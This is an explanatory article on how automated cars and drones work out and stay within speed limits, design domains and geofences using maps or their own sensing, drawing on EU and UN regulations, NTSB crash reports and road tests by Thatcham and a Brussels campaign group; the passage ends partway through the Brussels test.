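# Keeping learned controllers within legal and safety limits when their own sensing says where they are

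## What an operating limit is and what it takes to stay within one

An operating limit is a bound on a machine's behaviour set by someone other than the machine, such as a speed limit, a closed road, a no-fly zone for drones, or a list of weather conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself. Many of these limits apply only in certain places, so to obey them a machine must work out where it is or what is around it, often using only its own sensors. For example, when a car turns off a 50 km/h road into a street with a 30 km/h sign at the corner, it must determine which limit applies, compare its speed with that limit, and slow down to stay legal.

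Any one of these steps can fail on its own. If a parked delivery van hides the sign from the car's camera, the car carries on at 50 km/h, measuring and holding its speed correctly but with the wrong limit in memory. If the car reads the sign but its owner has fitted tyres with a circumference 10% larger than the software assumes, it registers 30 km/h while travelling at 33, because it calculates its speed from how fast the wheels turn. Even when the car has the correct limit and speed, the control program may follow the traffic ahead at 45 because it learned from recorded driving that mostly kept up with traffic.

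European law already has separate names for these steps. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the rules for intelligent speed assistance, which warns a speeding driver or slows the car. It defines the "applicable speed limit" as the legal maximum for the road and type of vehicle, the "perceived speed limit" as whatever the car's equipment has obtained from signs, signals or map data, and the "speedometer speed" as the speed on the car's display. A "speed control function" tries to keep the speedometer speed at or below the perceived limit, so the car can exceed the legal limit even when the function works perfectly. For limits in general, the corresponding terms are the actual limit, which legally holds at this place and time, and the system-determined limit, which the system takes to hold.

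The regulation allows some slack at every step. The car has up to 2 seconds after passing a clearly visible numerical sign to determine the new limit. The speed control function then has up to 1.5 seconds to intervene, and may slow the car by no more than 3 metres per second squared. A car that passes a 30 km/h sign at 50 km/h could therefore travel about 49 metres before it begins to slow, and about 69 metres before it reaches 30 km/h, and still meet the rule. The maker may also use a tolerance of up to 3% when comparing the car's speed with the limit. The requirement for identifying the limit correctly is much looser. On a real-world test drive with undamaged signs in clear weather, the car must have the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each of three types of road.

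A percentage is probably the only kind of pass mark that fits here, because a system usually gets the limit through perception, the part that turns sensor data into statements about the world, such as "a 30 km/h sign is ahead". Modern perception relies on neural networks, which give the most probable answer. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, explains that some answers will therefore always be wrong, and that there is no faulty line of code for an engineer to find and repair. He also warns that measured accuracy depends on the mix of test cases. If a network recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, it will score 94% on a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one with 100 cats and 900 dogs. A sign reader's score also depends on the mix of roads, and the separate 80% floor for each road type stops a car from passing on its motorway driving alone.

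The last step can also be learned. A learned controller is a control program whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error, while a conventional controller follows rules that a programmer wrote. In a conventional controller, an engineer can find the variable that holds the speed limit and check that the program uses it. Some driving systems now use a single network to turn camera images into steering and braking, and there may be no place in that network where anyone can read the speed limit. Someone watching such a car break the limit can't tell whether it failed to detect the sign or has learned to ignore it.

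A system can also exceed a known limit by design. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and controls speed while a driver watches, has a "Speed Offset" that lets the car exceed the posted limit by a margin the driver chooses, Claims Journal reported. Several Nordic authorities have objected to the feature.

### Who sets a limit, and how long it lasts

Traffic law is the most familiar source of limits, but the manufacturer of an automated system sets limits too. The operational design domain is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speed, time, area) for which the manufacturer designed the system. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, lets the manufacturer choose these conditions but requires the vehicle to stay within them. The system has to recognise rain and snow, fog,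 light, time of day, lane markings, the category of road and, where relevant, the geographical area. It also has to anticipate when it is about to leave its domain, and at the boundary it must bring the vehicle to a safe stop. A speed limit requires only a lower speed, whereas a vehicle that misjudges its design domain either stops for no reason or keeps driving in conditions for which nobody has shown it to be safe.

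How the maker defines the domain determines whether conditions nobody thought of fall inside it. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025), which applies the idea to farm machinery, describes two modes in an existing industry standard. A restrictive definition excludes everything it does not mention, and a permissive one includes it. If the definition does not mention dust, a driverless harvester that meets a dust cloud is outside its domain under the restrictive mode and inside it under the permissive one.

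Access rules are another source of limits. An airport keeps drones away from its runways, and a quarry keeps driverless trucks out of the area where people work on foot. Operators often store such a rule as a geofence, a boundary in coordinates that a machine must not cross or across which its permitted behaviour changes. These sources can overlap, as when a city closes a street to cars and so makes both a traffic law and an access rule. The same number can also come from different sources. On the example street, the 30 km/h limit is traffic law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) also caps automated valet parking at 30 km/h, but there the manufacturer specifies the actual maximum, taking into account posted limits and how narrow the car park is.

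Limits also differ in how long they last. The examples in this table are illustrations.

| Source of the limit | Permanent | Time-dependent | Temporary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic law | 30 km/h in a residential street | 30 km/h outside a school on weekday mornings | 60 km/h through roadworks |
| Maker's design conditions | Motorways only | Daylight only | No motorway driving pending a software fix |
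| Access rules | No drones near a runway | Shopping street closed to vehicles after 11:00 | Street closed around a fire |

Stored information becomes less useful from left to right. A map from last spring will contain the limit on the residential street. It can also contain the school limit, if it holds the timetable and the car has a clock, but it cannot contain the fire. Where a national default limit varies with the weather, the time of day or a trailer, the speed assistance rules allow the system to ignore the variation and assume the most common condition. They make no such exemption for temporary signs at roadworks. The European Commission lists recognising these signs as an aim of its track tests, and a car can pass using either a camera or real-time information from other vehicles.

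### With and without a driver

How much a misjudged limit matters depends on whether a person is still driving. The usual scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Its levels describe a feature rather than the whole vehicle because, as Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out, a car's feature may be switched off or unavailable. At Level 2, called partial automation, the system steers and controls speed while a human supervises throughout, so United Nations vehicle rules class it as a system that assists the driver. From Level 3 upwards, called automated driving, the system performs the whole driving task within its design domain. A Level 3 feature may still call on a person to take over, while a Level 4 feature has to reach a safe state without one.

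For Level 2, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the United Nations body that drafts vehicle rules, acknowledges that the actual limit and the system-determined one can differ. It states that full compliance with traffic rules may not be possible because the rules are complex and vary between countries, and it relies on the driver's continued involvement to compensate. It defines "active mode" as the mode in which the system "considers itself to be within its system boundaries" and is assisting the driver. A system could therefore be in active mode while outside its boundaries, although at Level 2 a driver is present who may notice.

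Nobody fills that seat at Level 4, so the European Commission's 2022 rules require a fully automated vehicle, without qualification, to obey the applicable speed limits and the traffic rules of the country where it drives. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified the countries party to its 1958 vehicle agreement of a broader draft regulation on automated driving systems, which will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months. According to UN News (2026), the regulation will require manufacturers to demonstrate compliance with traffic rules in simulation, on test tracks and in real-world trials.

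If an automated vehicle cannot continue, it should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, usually a stop, that lowers the risk of a crash. The wording is shifting, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a proposal to put "mitigated risk condition" into one table of the UN draft. Whether a stop in a live traffic lane qualifies is disputed. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) imagines a Level 4 car that hits a deer, loses critical sensors and can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in its lane may be the best it can do. The essay calls this the attainable condition and contrasts it with the expected one, a stop on the shoulder, which a working system could have reached. It argues that if whatever condition a damaged system could reach were good enough, any feature able to stop at all would count as Level 4, and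 Level 3 would cease to exist.

The argument is persuasive, and the deer example also applies to other limits that depend on sensing. A fault that leaves a car unable to tell which limit applies may also take away what it needs to stop somewhere sensible.

### From "what is the limit here?" to "where am I?"

In map-based enforcement, a machine looks up the limit stored for its estimated position. Estimating that position, usually relative to a map, is called localisation. In perception-based enforcement, the machine reads the limit from its surroundings, without a stored record. Let *z* be all the data from the sensors, including the satellite receiver. The map-based method estimates the position *x* = *f*(*z*) and then looks up the limit *M*(*x*), where *M* is the map. The perception-based method computes the limit directly, as *g*(*z*). Both methods therefore depend on sensor data, but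 the map-based method uses it to estimate the machine's position rather than the limit itself.

The change is worth making because the answers to the two questions are wrong in different places. A position error of 10 metres does no harm in the middle of a long 30 km/h zone, because the map gives 30 at both points. The same error can matter a great deal near the edge of the zone, or where a service road runs alongside a motorway. A missed sign, by contrast, causes an error that begins at the sign and can last until the next one, perhaps for the whole length of the zone. But the map can also be wrong. If *M* still holds last year's limit, the car will get the wrong limit every time it passes, even with perfect localisation.

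Regulators have begun to account for localisation error in the rules. The 2026 amendment on valet parking covers the case where a vehicle only appears to leave its design domain, for instance because its position estimate is temporarily inaccurate. If the system then confirms that the vehicle is inside, the European Commission sees no ground for a minimal risk condition, and the trip may continue at once. This seems reasonable at car-park speeds, but the clause does not specify what the vehicle should do in the seconds before confirmation, when the system cannot yet tell a false exit from a real one.

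Most road vehicles use both methods, so relying on perception alone is best seen as one end of a range. Tesla's system detects speed limits using cameras and map data, according to Claims Journal, but Tesla still tells drivers in its manual not to rely on the system alone for the limit. Waymo's driverless taxis are nearer the other end, with detailed maps that the company prepares in advance, but they must still detect cones that a road crew put out that morning.

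Some machines are much closer to the pure case. A drone that loses its satellite signal under a bridge may have a correct geofence in memory but no position to compare with it, unless its camera can supply one. An aircraft landing by camera is closer still. A neural network finds the runway in the image and estimates the aircraft's position relative to it. The permitted approach path is fixed to the runway, so the same estimate determines both where the limit is and how far the aircraft is from it. In the 30 km/h street, the camera read the sign and the wheels gave the speed, so a dirty lens did not affect the speed reading. But if the network places the runway 20 metres too far to the left, the aircraft can fly 20 metres to the left of the true centreline while its measured deviation is zero.

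## Limits stored in a map

With a map, a car can have a limit in memory before its sensors can detect it. In the earlier example, if the map contains the street's 30 km/h limit, the car can still apply it when a delivery van is parked in front of the sign, as long as the car correctly identifies the street it has turned into. Map-based enforcement takes five steps: someone surveys the road, a map maker encodes the limit, the car estimates its position, software looks up the limit for that position, and the controller acts on it.

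Survey vehicles can collect limits by photographing signs, but the authorities that set the limits also have records of them. Since January 2025, EU rules have required data holders to share speed limits through national access points, as van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard (2025) explain in *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems*. Companies that provide traffic information must use this official data once it reaches a minimum quality. TISA, the industry association responsible for this guideline, was still developing a five-star rating to help define that minimum.

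The map maker then attaches each limit to a stretch of road, with any conditions such as hours or vehicle types. A number on a sign is easy to copy, but a sign that marks the start of a town usually has no number, so the limit has to come from national law. The car must therefore identify which country it is in. Van der Laan and colleagues list this among the points that the EU's speed assistance rules do not define well enough.

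Maps can also record whether a car may use an automated feature at all. The NDS Association's *NDS.Live Specification* (2026) describes a map format in which a server marks each road or lane as allowed or prohibited for a given feature, using data on infrastructure and reports from other vehicles. The feature must stay off where it is prohibited, and even where it is allowed, the vehicle must check conditions with its own sensors before switching it on. The marking can depend on the time of day, so a manufacturer could permit a motorway feature only outside rush hour without issuing a new map. Wrongly marking a road as allowed is the more serious error because it leaves the vehicle's sensors as the only safeguard, while wrongly prohibiting a road only inconveniences the driver.

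A car can find its place in the map by using satellites or by matching what its cameras, radar or lidar (a laser scanner) detect to features in the map. Reid, Neish and Manning (2022), in *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the two methods as complementary. Satellite positioning works best under open sky and can fail between tall buildings. Matching can use those buildings as landmarks, but it has trouble on an open rural highway where one kilometre looks much like the next. Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, keep the position estimate current during gaps in the other measurements. The software then picks the stretch of road that best fits the car's estimated position and direction of travel, and retrieves the limit stored for it.

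### How certain the position has to be

A car can't measure its own position error, because that would require knowing its true position. Aviation engineers deal with this by having the navigation system continually calculate an upper bound on the error, called the protection level. Reid, Houts and colleagues at Ford applied the method to cars in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). The alert limit is the largest protection level at which the vehicle may keep operating, and the designer sets it in advance from the geometry of the road. Integrity risk is the probability that the true error is larger than the protection level, so that the car acts on a wrong position without warning.

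Suppose the alert limit is 2.3 m. The car may use its position when the protection level is 1.5 m, but not if buildings block some of the satellites and the protection level rises to 4 m, even if the position is exactly right. The dangerous case is a protection level of 1.5 m with a true error of 5 m, because the car gets no warning to stop relying on the position.

The Ford team wanted a fully automated car to locate itself with enough certainty to stay in its lane. A US freeway lane is 3.6 m wide and the widest passenger vehicle is 2.1 m, which leaves 0.75 m on each side. Bends in the road reduce this to 0.72 m. Error in the car's estimated heading takes up more of the space, so the final alert limit is 0.57 m to the side and 1.40 m along the road. On local streets, where lanes are narrow and corners are tight, both limits fall to 0.29 m.

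The integrity risk is derived from a target for fatal crashes. The team aimed to make driving about a hundred times safer, or about as safe as commercial aviation, which would mean two fatal crashes in ten billion miles. They assumed that one failure in a hundred would be fatal, split the permitted failures equally between the vehicle's hardware and its driving system, and gave localisation a tenth of the driving system's share. This allows one localisation failure in a billion miles, which they convert to about one in 100 million hours. The two figures match only at around 10 mph, the lowest speed they considered, so the hourly figure is stricter on a motorway.

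A stored limit usually requires less precision than this. To apply a motorway's speed limit, or to confine a feature to motorways, the car only needs to know which road it is on. For US freeways, the 2022 paper sets a sideways alert limit of 2.26 m for this task and allows an equal error in the map. Large positioning and map errors are unlikely to coincide, so the combined limit is 3.19 m rather than the sum of 4.52 m. The paper also accepts one failure per million hours because a human driver is supervising, although it assumes that the driver will miss 40% of the system's failures.

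The table compares these figures with those that the two papers give for aircraft and trains.

| Task | Alert limit | Accepted integrity risk |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft approach, pilot decides at a height of 60 m | 40 m horizontal, 10 m vertical | 1 in 10 million approaches |
| Fully automatic landing | 17 m horizontal, 5.3 m vertical | 1 in a billion approaches |
| Telling parallel railway tracks apart | 2.5 m | 1 in a billion hours |
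| Telling which US freeway a supervised car is on | 2.26 m sideways | 1 in a million hours |
| Keeping a fully automated car in its freeway lane | 0.57 m sideways | 1 in 100 million hours |

Showing that a system meets these requirements is much harder than setting them. A single car would need more than 11,000 years of continuous driving to accumulate 100 million hours. Engineers can instead extrapolate from everyday errors by assuming a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). On that assumption, a car meets the 0.57 m limit if 95% of its sideways errors are below 0.20 m, which a test team can measure.

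Reid and colleagues acknowledge that real errors may not be Gaussian. A car that has matched its surroundings to the wrong road could be 15 m from its true position while its protection level is less than a metre. Thousands of hours of data on 10 cm errors would be of very little use for estimating how often this happens.

### The margin before a boundary

Position error also affects how early a car has to react. Imagine a road that is closed from a certain point onwards, so that the car must stop before reaching it. Let *v* be the car's speed, *t* the delay before it brakes, *a* its deceleration and *e* the bound on its position error. The car has to start reacting at a distance of

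*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*

before the boundary. At 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 3 m/s², it travels about 7 m during the delay and 32 m while braking. It therefore needs about 39 m plus the position error. The 2022 paper allows 3.1 m along a local road for localisation and map error combined, which brings the total to about 42 m. If the bound were 10 m, the car would need 49 m.

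Suppose the car has no map and first recognises the boundary from 30 m away. After the delay, 23 m remain. The car crosses the boundary at about 7.4 m/s (27 km/h) and stops roughly 9 m inside the closed road. Braking at 6 m/s² would stop it in time, but would be unpleasant for passengers and might surprise the driver behind.

A map is more useful when the car needs more distance to slow down. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h takes about 28 m under the same assumptions, so a car that recognises the sign at 30 m can just slow down in time without a map. Stopping from 130 km/h takes about 235 m. A camera would struggle to read a sign from that far away, but a map can supply the boundary's location kilometres in advance.

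### Cars confined to mapped roads

Some manufacturers use stored boundaries to keep a driving feature on the roads they designed it for. General Motors did this with Super Cruise, a hands-free system released in 2017 for highways mapped in advance. Ford's BlueCruise and Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, follow the same principle.

A mapped boundary may limit only part of what a system can do. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the BlueCruise driver-assistance system after two fatal crashes in early 2024. According to its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the hands-free mode works at up to 80 mph and only in "Blue Zones", which are highways with dedicated entry and exit ramps, detailed maps and suitable lanes and bends. A second mode requires the driver's hands on the wheel, is not restricted by road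 type and works at up to 113 mph. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the car automatically switches to hands-on mode. The map therefore determines whether the driver may let go of the wheel, but the car can steer itself on most roads with suitable lane markings.

Tesla's Autosteer, the steering part of its Autopilot system, had no such boundary, and drivers could switch it on wherever it detected lanes. In May 2016, a driver using Autopilot near Williston, Florida, died when a truck turned left in front of his car. CBS News reported that Tesla had told owners to use the system only on limited-access highways. Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017) reported that this road had occasional intersections, yet the software allowed automated steering at up to 90 mph. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said the system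 had "worked as designed".

In its crash report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, adopted in September 2017, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers build in safeguards to limit automated control systems to the conditions they were designed for. Sumwalt suggested that manufacturers could use satellite positioning and maps to do this, KQED reported. Tesla had already shortened the time before a hands-off warning and made the timing depend partly on the road, according to ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*. This change did not confine Autosteer to particular roads.

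In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, had concluded that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla issued a software update that made alerts more prominent and added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways. Drivers could still switch Autosteer on when they were not on those highways. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

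In April 2026, more than two years after the recall, the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still listed the 2017 recommendation to manufacturers as open, with the status "acceptable action". The board had closed a companion recommendation in September 2024, according to its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. Two requests to NHTSA also remained open, one to find a way of verifying manufacturers' safeguards and the other to evaluate whether drivers' ability to use Autopilot outside its intended conditions poses an unreasonable risk.

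Geofencing would have kept Autosteer off the road near Williston, but it cannot ensure that conditions on a permitted road are suitable. In March 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise, its hands-free driving system, hit two stationary cars at 72 mph in a Philadelphia work zone, killing their drivers. The roadworks had narrowed the lanes, but they were still within BlueCruise's operating limits. The speed limit in the work zone was 45 mph, but the car's map listed it as 55.

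Ford's speed assistance gives the camera priority over the map when the two disagree, and the signs were clearly visible, so the NTSB thought the car should have been able to detect the lower limit. However, BlueCruise works with or without speed assistance. None of the car's data sources recorded whether speed assistance was on or what limit it had determined, so the investigators relied on the car's speed to infer that it was off. Even with speed assistance on, the driver could have set a tolerance of 20 mph and approached the stationary cars at 65 mph.

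The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the driver, who was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. It also listed Ford's inadequate integration of speed assistance with BlueCruise as a contributing factor. Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). This doesn't address the NTSB's criticism, which was about the system's design.

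### Drones and enforced geofences

For years, drones were the best-known example of machines that enforced their own geofences. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, stored restricted zones in its software, and its drones would not enter them unless the pilot had permission to unlock them. DJI removed this enforcement in the United States in January 2025, after a similar change in Europe the year before. Pilots now see zones based on official aviation data and receive a warning, which they can dismiss.

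DJI argued that pilots are responsible for obeying airspace rules and that US regulators had never required the company to enforce them. It also pointed out that drones now broadcast their identity, so the authorities can trace offenders, and that the old locks had delayed legitimate flights, including some by emergency services. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, and he was especially concerned about pilots who were less aware of the restrictions. DJI announced the change days after a drone struck a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles, but enforcement was still in place at the time, so the collision isn't evidence that removing it was a mistake.

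EU rules require "geo-awareness" in several classes of drone. These drones must be able to load the zones that member states define and must warn the pilot of a possible breach. They must also warn the pilot when their positioning is too poor for the function to work, much as a car should stop relying on its position once the protection level exceeds the alert limit. Manufacturers can decide whether a drone will also refuse to cross the boundary.

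Both sides of the DJI dispute have a point. Tracing an offender does not prevent the flight, and a warning works only if the pilot pays attention. But a lock can ground a rescue team when the map is out of date. DJI's argument is weaker for a drone that flies itself, because there may be no pilot to respond to the warning.

### Where stored limits go wrong

A map starts to go out of date once the survey ends. When a city lowers a street's limit from 50 to 30 km/h, the change has to pass from the authority to the map maker and then to each car. Suppose that 3% of limits change every year and a car updates its map annually. On average, about 1.5% of its limits will be wrong, which is well within the 10% error that the EU's speed assistance test allows. But these errors are all on streets where an authority has recently changed the limit, often because it considered the old one too dangerous.

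A record can also be wrong from the start, for example if the map maker assigns a limit for trucks to all vehicles. Buyers may find it hard to compare maps for such errors. Van der Laan and colleagues warn that testing bodies may get different results without an agreed method. Map makers also compete on how they assess quality, which the guideline allows.

A car can retrieve the wrong limit from a perfect map if it misidentifies its road. The 2022 paper requires 95% of sideways errors to be below 0.90 m to identify which freeway a car is on. The Ford team puts the accuracy of ordinary GPS at about 3 m, which may be too coarse to tell a motorway from its service road. Roads can also lie on top of each other, as at the five-level "High Five" interchange in Dallas, so a car with no sideways error can still retrieve the limit for the road above. Reid and colleagues set the vertical alert limit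 at 1.47 m, based on a minimum clearance of 4.4 m between levels.

In a tunnel, a car loses its satellite signal and may have to estimate its position from how far its wheels have turned. The car in the earlier example, whose tyres were 10% larger than its software assumed, would measure only about 910 m by the end of a 1 km tunnel. If the limit changed at the exit, the car would apply the new one about 100 m late, unless the returning satellite signal corrected its position first. It could avoid much of this error by using satellite positions to correct the assumed tyre size before entering the tunnel. A false satellite signal can be worse than no signal, because the car may keep using it.

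Map makers reply that the cars themselves can keep the map up to date. The NDS Association describes a scheme in which vehicles send sensor data back to the server, which can then change the markings for the whole fleet. Reid and colleagues allow the map as much error as a car's own localisation so that ordinary cars can do the mapping. This should work well on busy roads. If the server waits for five matching reports before changing a limit, the map could show the new limit within minutes on a motorway with hundreds of connected cars an hour. On a road that one such car uses each day, the update would take five days, and until then every car relying on the map would have the old limit.

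## Permanent limits read from signs and the road

A car that reads signs can apply a new limit the first time it passes the sign, without waiting for a map update. Its software has to detect the sign in the camera image, classify it, determine whether it applies to this vehicle in this lane, store the limit, and determine where the limit ends.

A neural network detects signs by drawing a box around anything that looks like one, then classifies the contents as, for example, "30 km/h limit" or "no overtaking". The sign may be only a few pixels wide. If a camera spreads 1,920 pixels over a 65-degree view, a sign 60 cm across is about 15 pixels wide at 60 m and 45 pixels wide at 20 m. At 50 km/h, the car covers the 40 m between those points in nearly three seconds, and a camera running at 30 frames per second takes about 86 pictures in that time. The software can combine these pictures, so one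 blurred frame does little harm. The remaining errors tend to affect every frame, as when the sun is low or a branch covers half the number.

### Deciding what a sign governs

Adding pictures helps less with deciding whether a sign applies. Suppose a car on a motorway with a 120 km/h limit passes an exit where a 60 km/h sign stands beside the slip road, clearly visible from the motorway. If the software classifies the sign correctly and applies it, the car will brake to 60 km/h in fast traffic. The sign does apply to cars taking the exit, so the software needs to know where the sign stands, how the lanes divide and which way the car is going before it can reject the sign.

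Lorries and coaches in many European countries carry round stickers on the back showing the vehicle's own maximum speed, and one that reads "80" can look very much like a road sign. Motion helps software tell the two apart. A sign on a post grows in the image and then slides out of view, while a sticker stays the same size if the car follows the lorry at a constant distance. The software can't use this difference in a traffic jam when nothing is moving.

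A 30 km/h zone may have signs only at its entrances, and the limit holds on every street inside until the car passes a sign that ends it. After a few turns, the camera image may not distinguish the street from a 50 km/h street outside the zone. If the owner parks in the zone overnight, the car must still have the limit in memory the next morning. An ordinary speed-limit sign in Belgium applies only as far as the next junction. Both kinds of sign show the same number, so software that mistakes a zone sign for an ordinary one will drop the limit at the first junction.

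The current limit therefore depends on what the sensors recorded earlier as well as on what they detect now. Let *L*ₜ be the system-determined limit at time *t*, *o*ₜ what the camera has just detected and *r*ₜ the car's route. Then

*L*ₜ = *h*(*L*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ, *r*ₜ),

where *h* is the software's rule for keeping or replacing the old limit. If *L*ₜ₋₁ is wrong and no new sign appears, *L*ₜ will usually be wrong too.

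### Limits without a number

Some limits never appear as a number on the road, so a car that reads a town sign needs national law to interpret it, just as a map maker does. The limit in towns is 50 km/h across most of Belgium, but in Brussels the general limit is 30 km/h, with 50 or 70 km/h on certain major roads and 20 km/h in residential zones, according to the Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30*. A car that applied the usual Belgian town limit would be wrong on most Brussels streets, even if it recognised every town sign.

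In Britain, a road with street lights normally has a limit of 30 mph, or 20 mph in Wales, unless signs show a different one. A camera system that only looks for round signs cannot detect this default limit. It could recognise the lamp posts, but it would also need at least a rough position to know whether it was in Wales. Perception-based enforcement can work without a stored limit for each street, but it still needs stored traffic laws and some idea of which ones apply.

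### What benchmarks measure

Researchers have tested classification for longer than any of the later steps. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark contains more than 50,000 pictures of 43 kinds of sign. By 2012, a set of neural networks had classified 99.46% of its test pictures correctly, slightly better than the human average of 98.84%. Each picture shows a single sign cropped from its surroundings, so the benchmark doesn't test detection or anything involving lanes, zones or junctions.

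Researchers studying driving without a prepared map have begun to address some of these questions. Networks such as MapTR draw lane lines, road edges and crossings from camera images as the car moves, which could supply the lane layout that the slip-road case needs. The OpenLane-V2 benchmark tests whether a network can also connect traffic lights and signs to the lanes they govern. Early systems scored much lower on these connections than on detection, partly because a connection counts only if the system has found both the lane and the sign. The signs in this benchmark are about directions, such as "no left turn", so a high score would be little evidence that a network can match speed limits to lanes.

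Excellent classification is not enough, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that a system detects 98% of signs, classifies 99.5% of those correctly, correctly decides whether the sign applies to its lane and vehicle type 95% of the time, retains the limit 97% of the time and stops applying it at the right point 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets the whole sequence right 85% of the time. Perfect classification would raise this to about 86%. These rates are invented, but any system whose weak points lie in the later steps will gain just as little from a better classifier.

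### Road tests in Britain

Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicles and rates them for insurers, tested intelligent speed assistance in an MG ZS, a BMW i5 and a Tesla Model Y. The tests, published in June 2026, took more than three weeks and covered a little over 4,500 miles (about 7,200 km) on a variety of roads, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. The team recorded whether the car displayed the correct limit each time the limit changed, and compared the results with accuracy over distance, the measure used in the EU's approval test.

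| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

The MG was therefore wrong at about one change in four, although it exceeded the EU's 90% requirement, which is measured by distance. Thatcham did not count delays of up to two seconds as errors, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, so delays within the legal allowance do not explain the result. The Tesla had trouble with LED signs and in the countryside, where Thatcham's engineers found its map data weaker. The tests covered complete systems, so the scores can't show how well any of the cameras would have done alone.

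Three cars are a small sample. Thatcham estimates that their systems represent about 10% of those in new cars, so the others could be better or worse.

The size of the errors matters too. Yousif Al-Ani, a senior engineer at Thatcham, told Auto Express that when the Tesla was wrong, it was usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW's errors were much larger. The BMW made the fewest mistakes, but one of them could have had worse consequences if the car had been controlling its own speed.

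All three cars also displayed limits that do not exist on British public roads. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reported repeated readings of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Some of the low readings may have come from signs in private car parks. Thatcham wants manufacturers to filter out any value that is not a legal limit in the country. This simple fix would prevent the most absurd errors, such as a car on cruise control speeding up towards 100 mph. It would not catch a 40 mph sign read from the wrong road, because 40 mph is a legal limit.

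Thatcham's main worry is that drivers will switch off a system they don't trust. Drivers do not seem to object to speed assistance itself. IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026), a draft test from an American road-safety institute, cites a 2025 survey in which more than 60% of US drivers said they would accept warnings when they exceed the limit, and about half said they would accept a system that slowed the car.

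### Accuracy by distance and by sign change

Measuring accuracy by distance gives most weight to long stretches with a single limit, where the car only has to remember the limit. On a 20 km drive into a city, for example, the limit might be 70 km/h for 17 km, then 50, 30 and 20 km/h for 1 km each. If the car gets the first two limits right but misses the signs for the last two, it keeps 50 km/h in memory and has the correct limit for 18 of the 20 km, or 90%. But it has identified only two of the four limits, or 50%, and it is wrong on the two streets where people are most likely to be walking in the road.

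Measuring accuracy by distance also gives a minute on a fast road more weight than a minute on a slow one. At the legal speeds, this drive takes just under 21 minutes, and the car has the wrong limit for five of them, so its accuracy by time is 76%.

The Thatcham figures show the same effect. The MG was wrong at 25.7% of changes but over only 8.7% of the distance. If its errors had lasted as long as its correct readings, the two percentages would have been about equal, so its errors must have fallen mostly on short stretches, or the car must have corrected many of them before the next change. For the BMW, the percentage of distance was only about a sixth of the percentage of changes.

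Al-Ani suggested that a car should be correct at a minimum of 90% of changes of limit. Of the three cars, only the BMW would have passed, and narrowly. Thatcham is asking regulators to add this measure to the approval test. There is good reason to keep the old measure too, because counting changes treats an error that lasts 100 metres the same as one that lasts 10 km. It can also miss an error that begins between signs, such as when the car reads a number on the back of a lorry on a motorway.

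Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars in Europe, rated speed assistance as "adequate" in both the MG and the BMW 5 Series, the i5's model family. Its procedure then included 60 miles on mixed roads and further checks on a track. Its new road tests will cover around 1,200 miles in at least three countries, Autocar reported. Testing in more countries should expose more of the errors that come from national rules, provided that the routes include enough changes of speed limit.

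### A test in Brussels

In July 2026, Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in Brussels. The car read many speed-limit signs correctly but then applied a different limit. *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (Johanna.be, 2026) presents the main findings, and Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* describes the method in more detail.

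The group drove one new Model 3 for about 400 km in dry weather over three days. It chose 29 road sections with a 30 km/h limit in the Brussels region and made 59 passes over them, repeating some. It set the system's speed offset to zero and switched off the Contextual Max Speed function, so the driver had not given the car permission to exceed the limit. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) urges European authorities to reject two speed-related functions, including the offset, but the offset played no part in these results.

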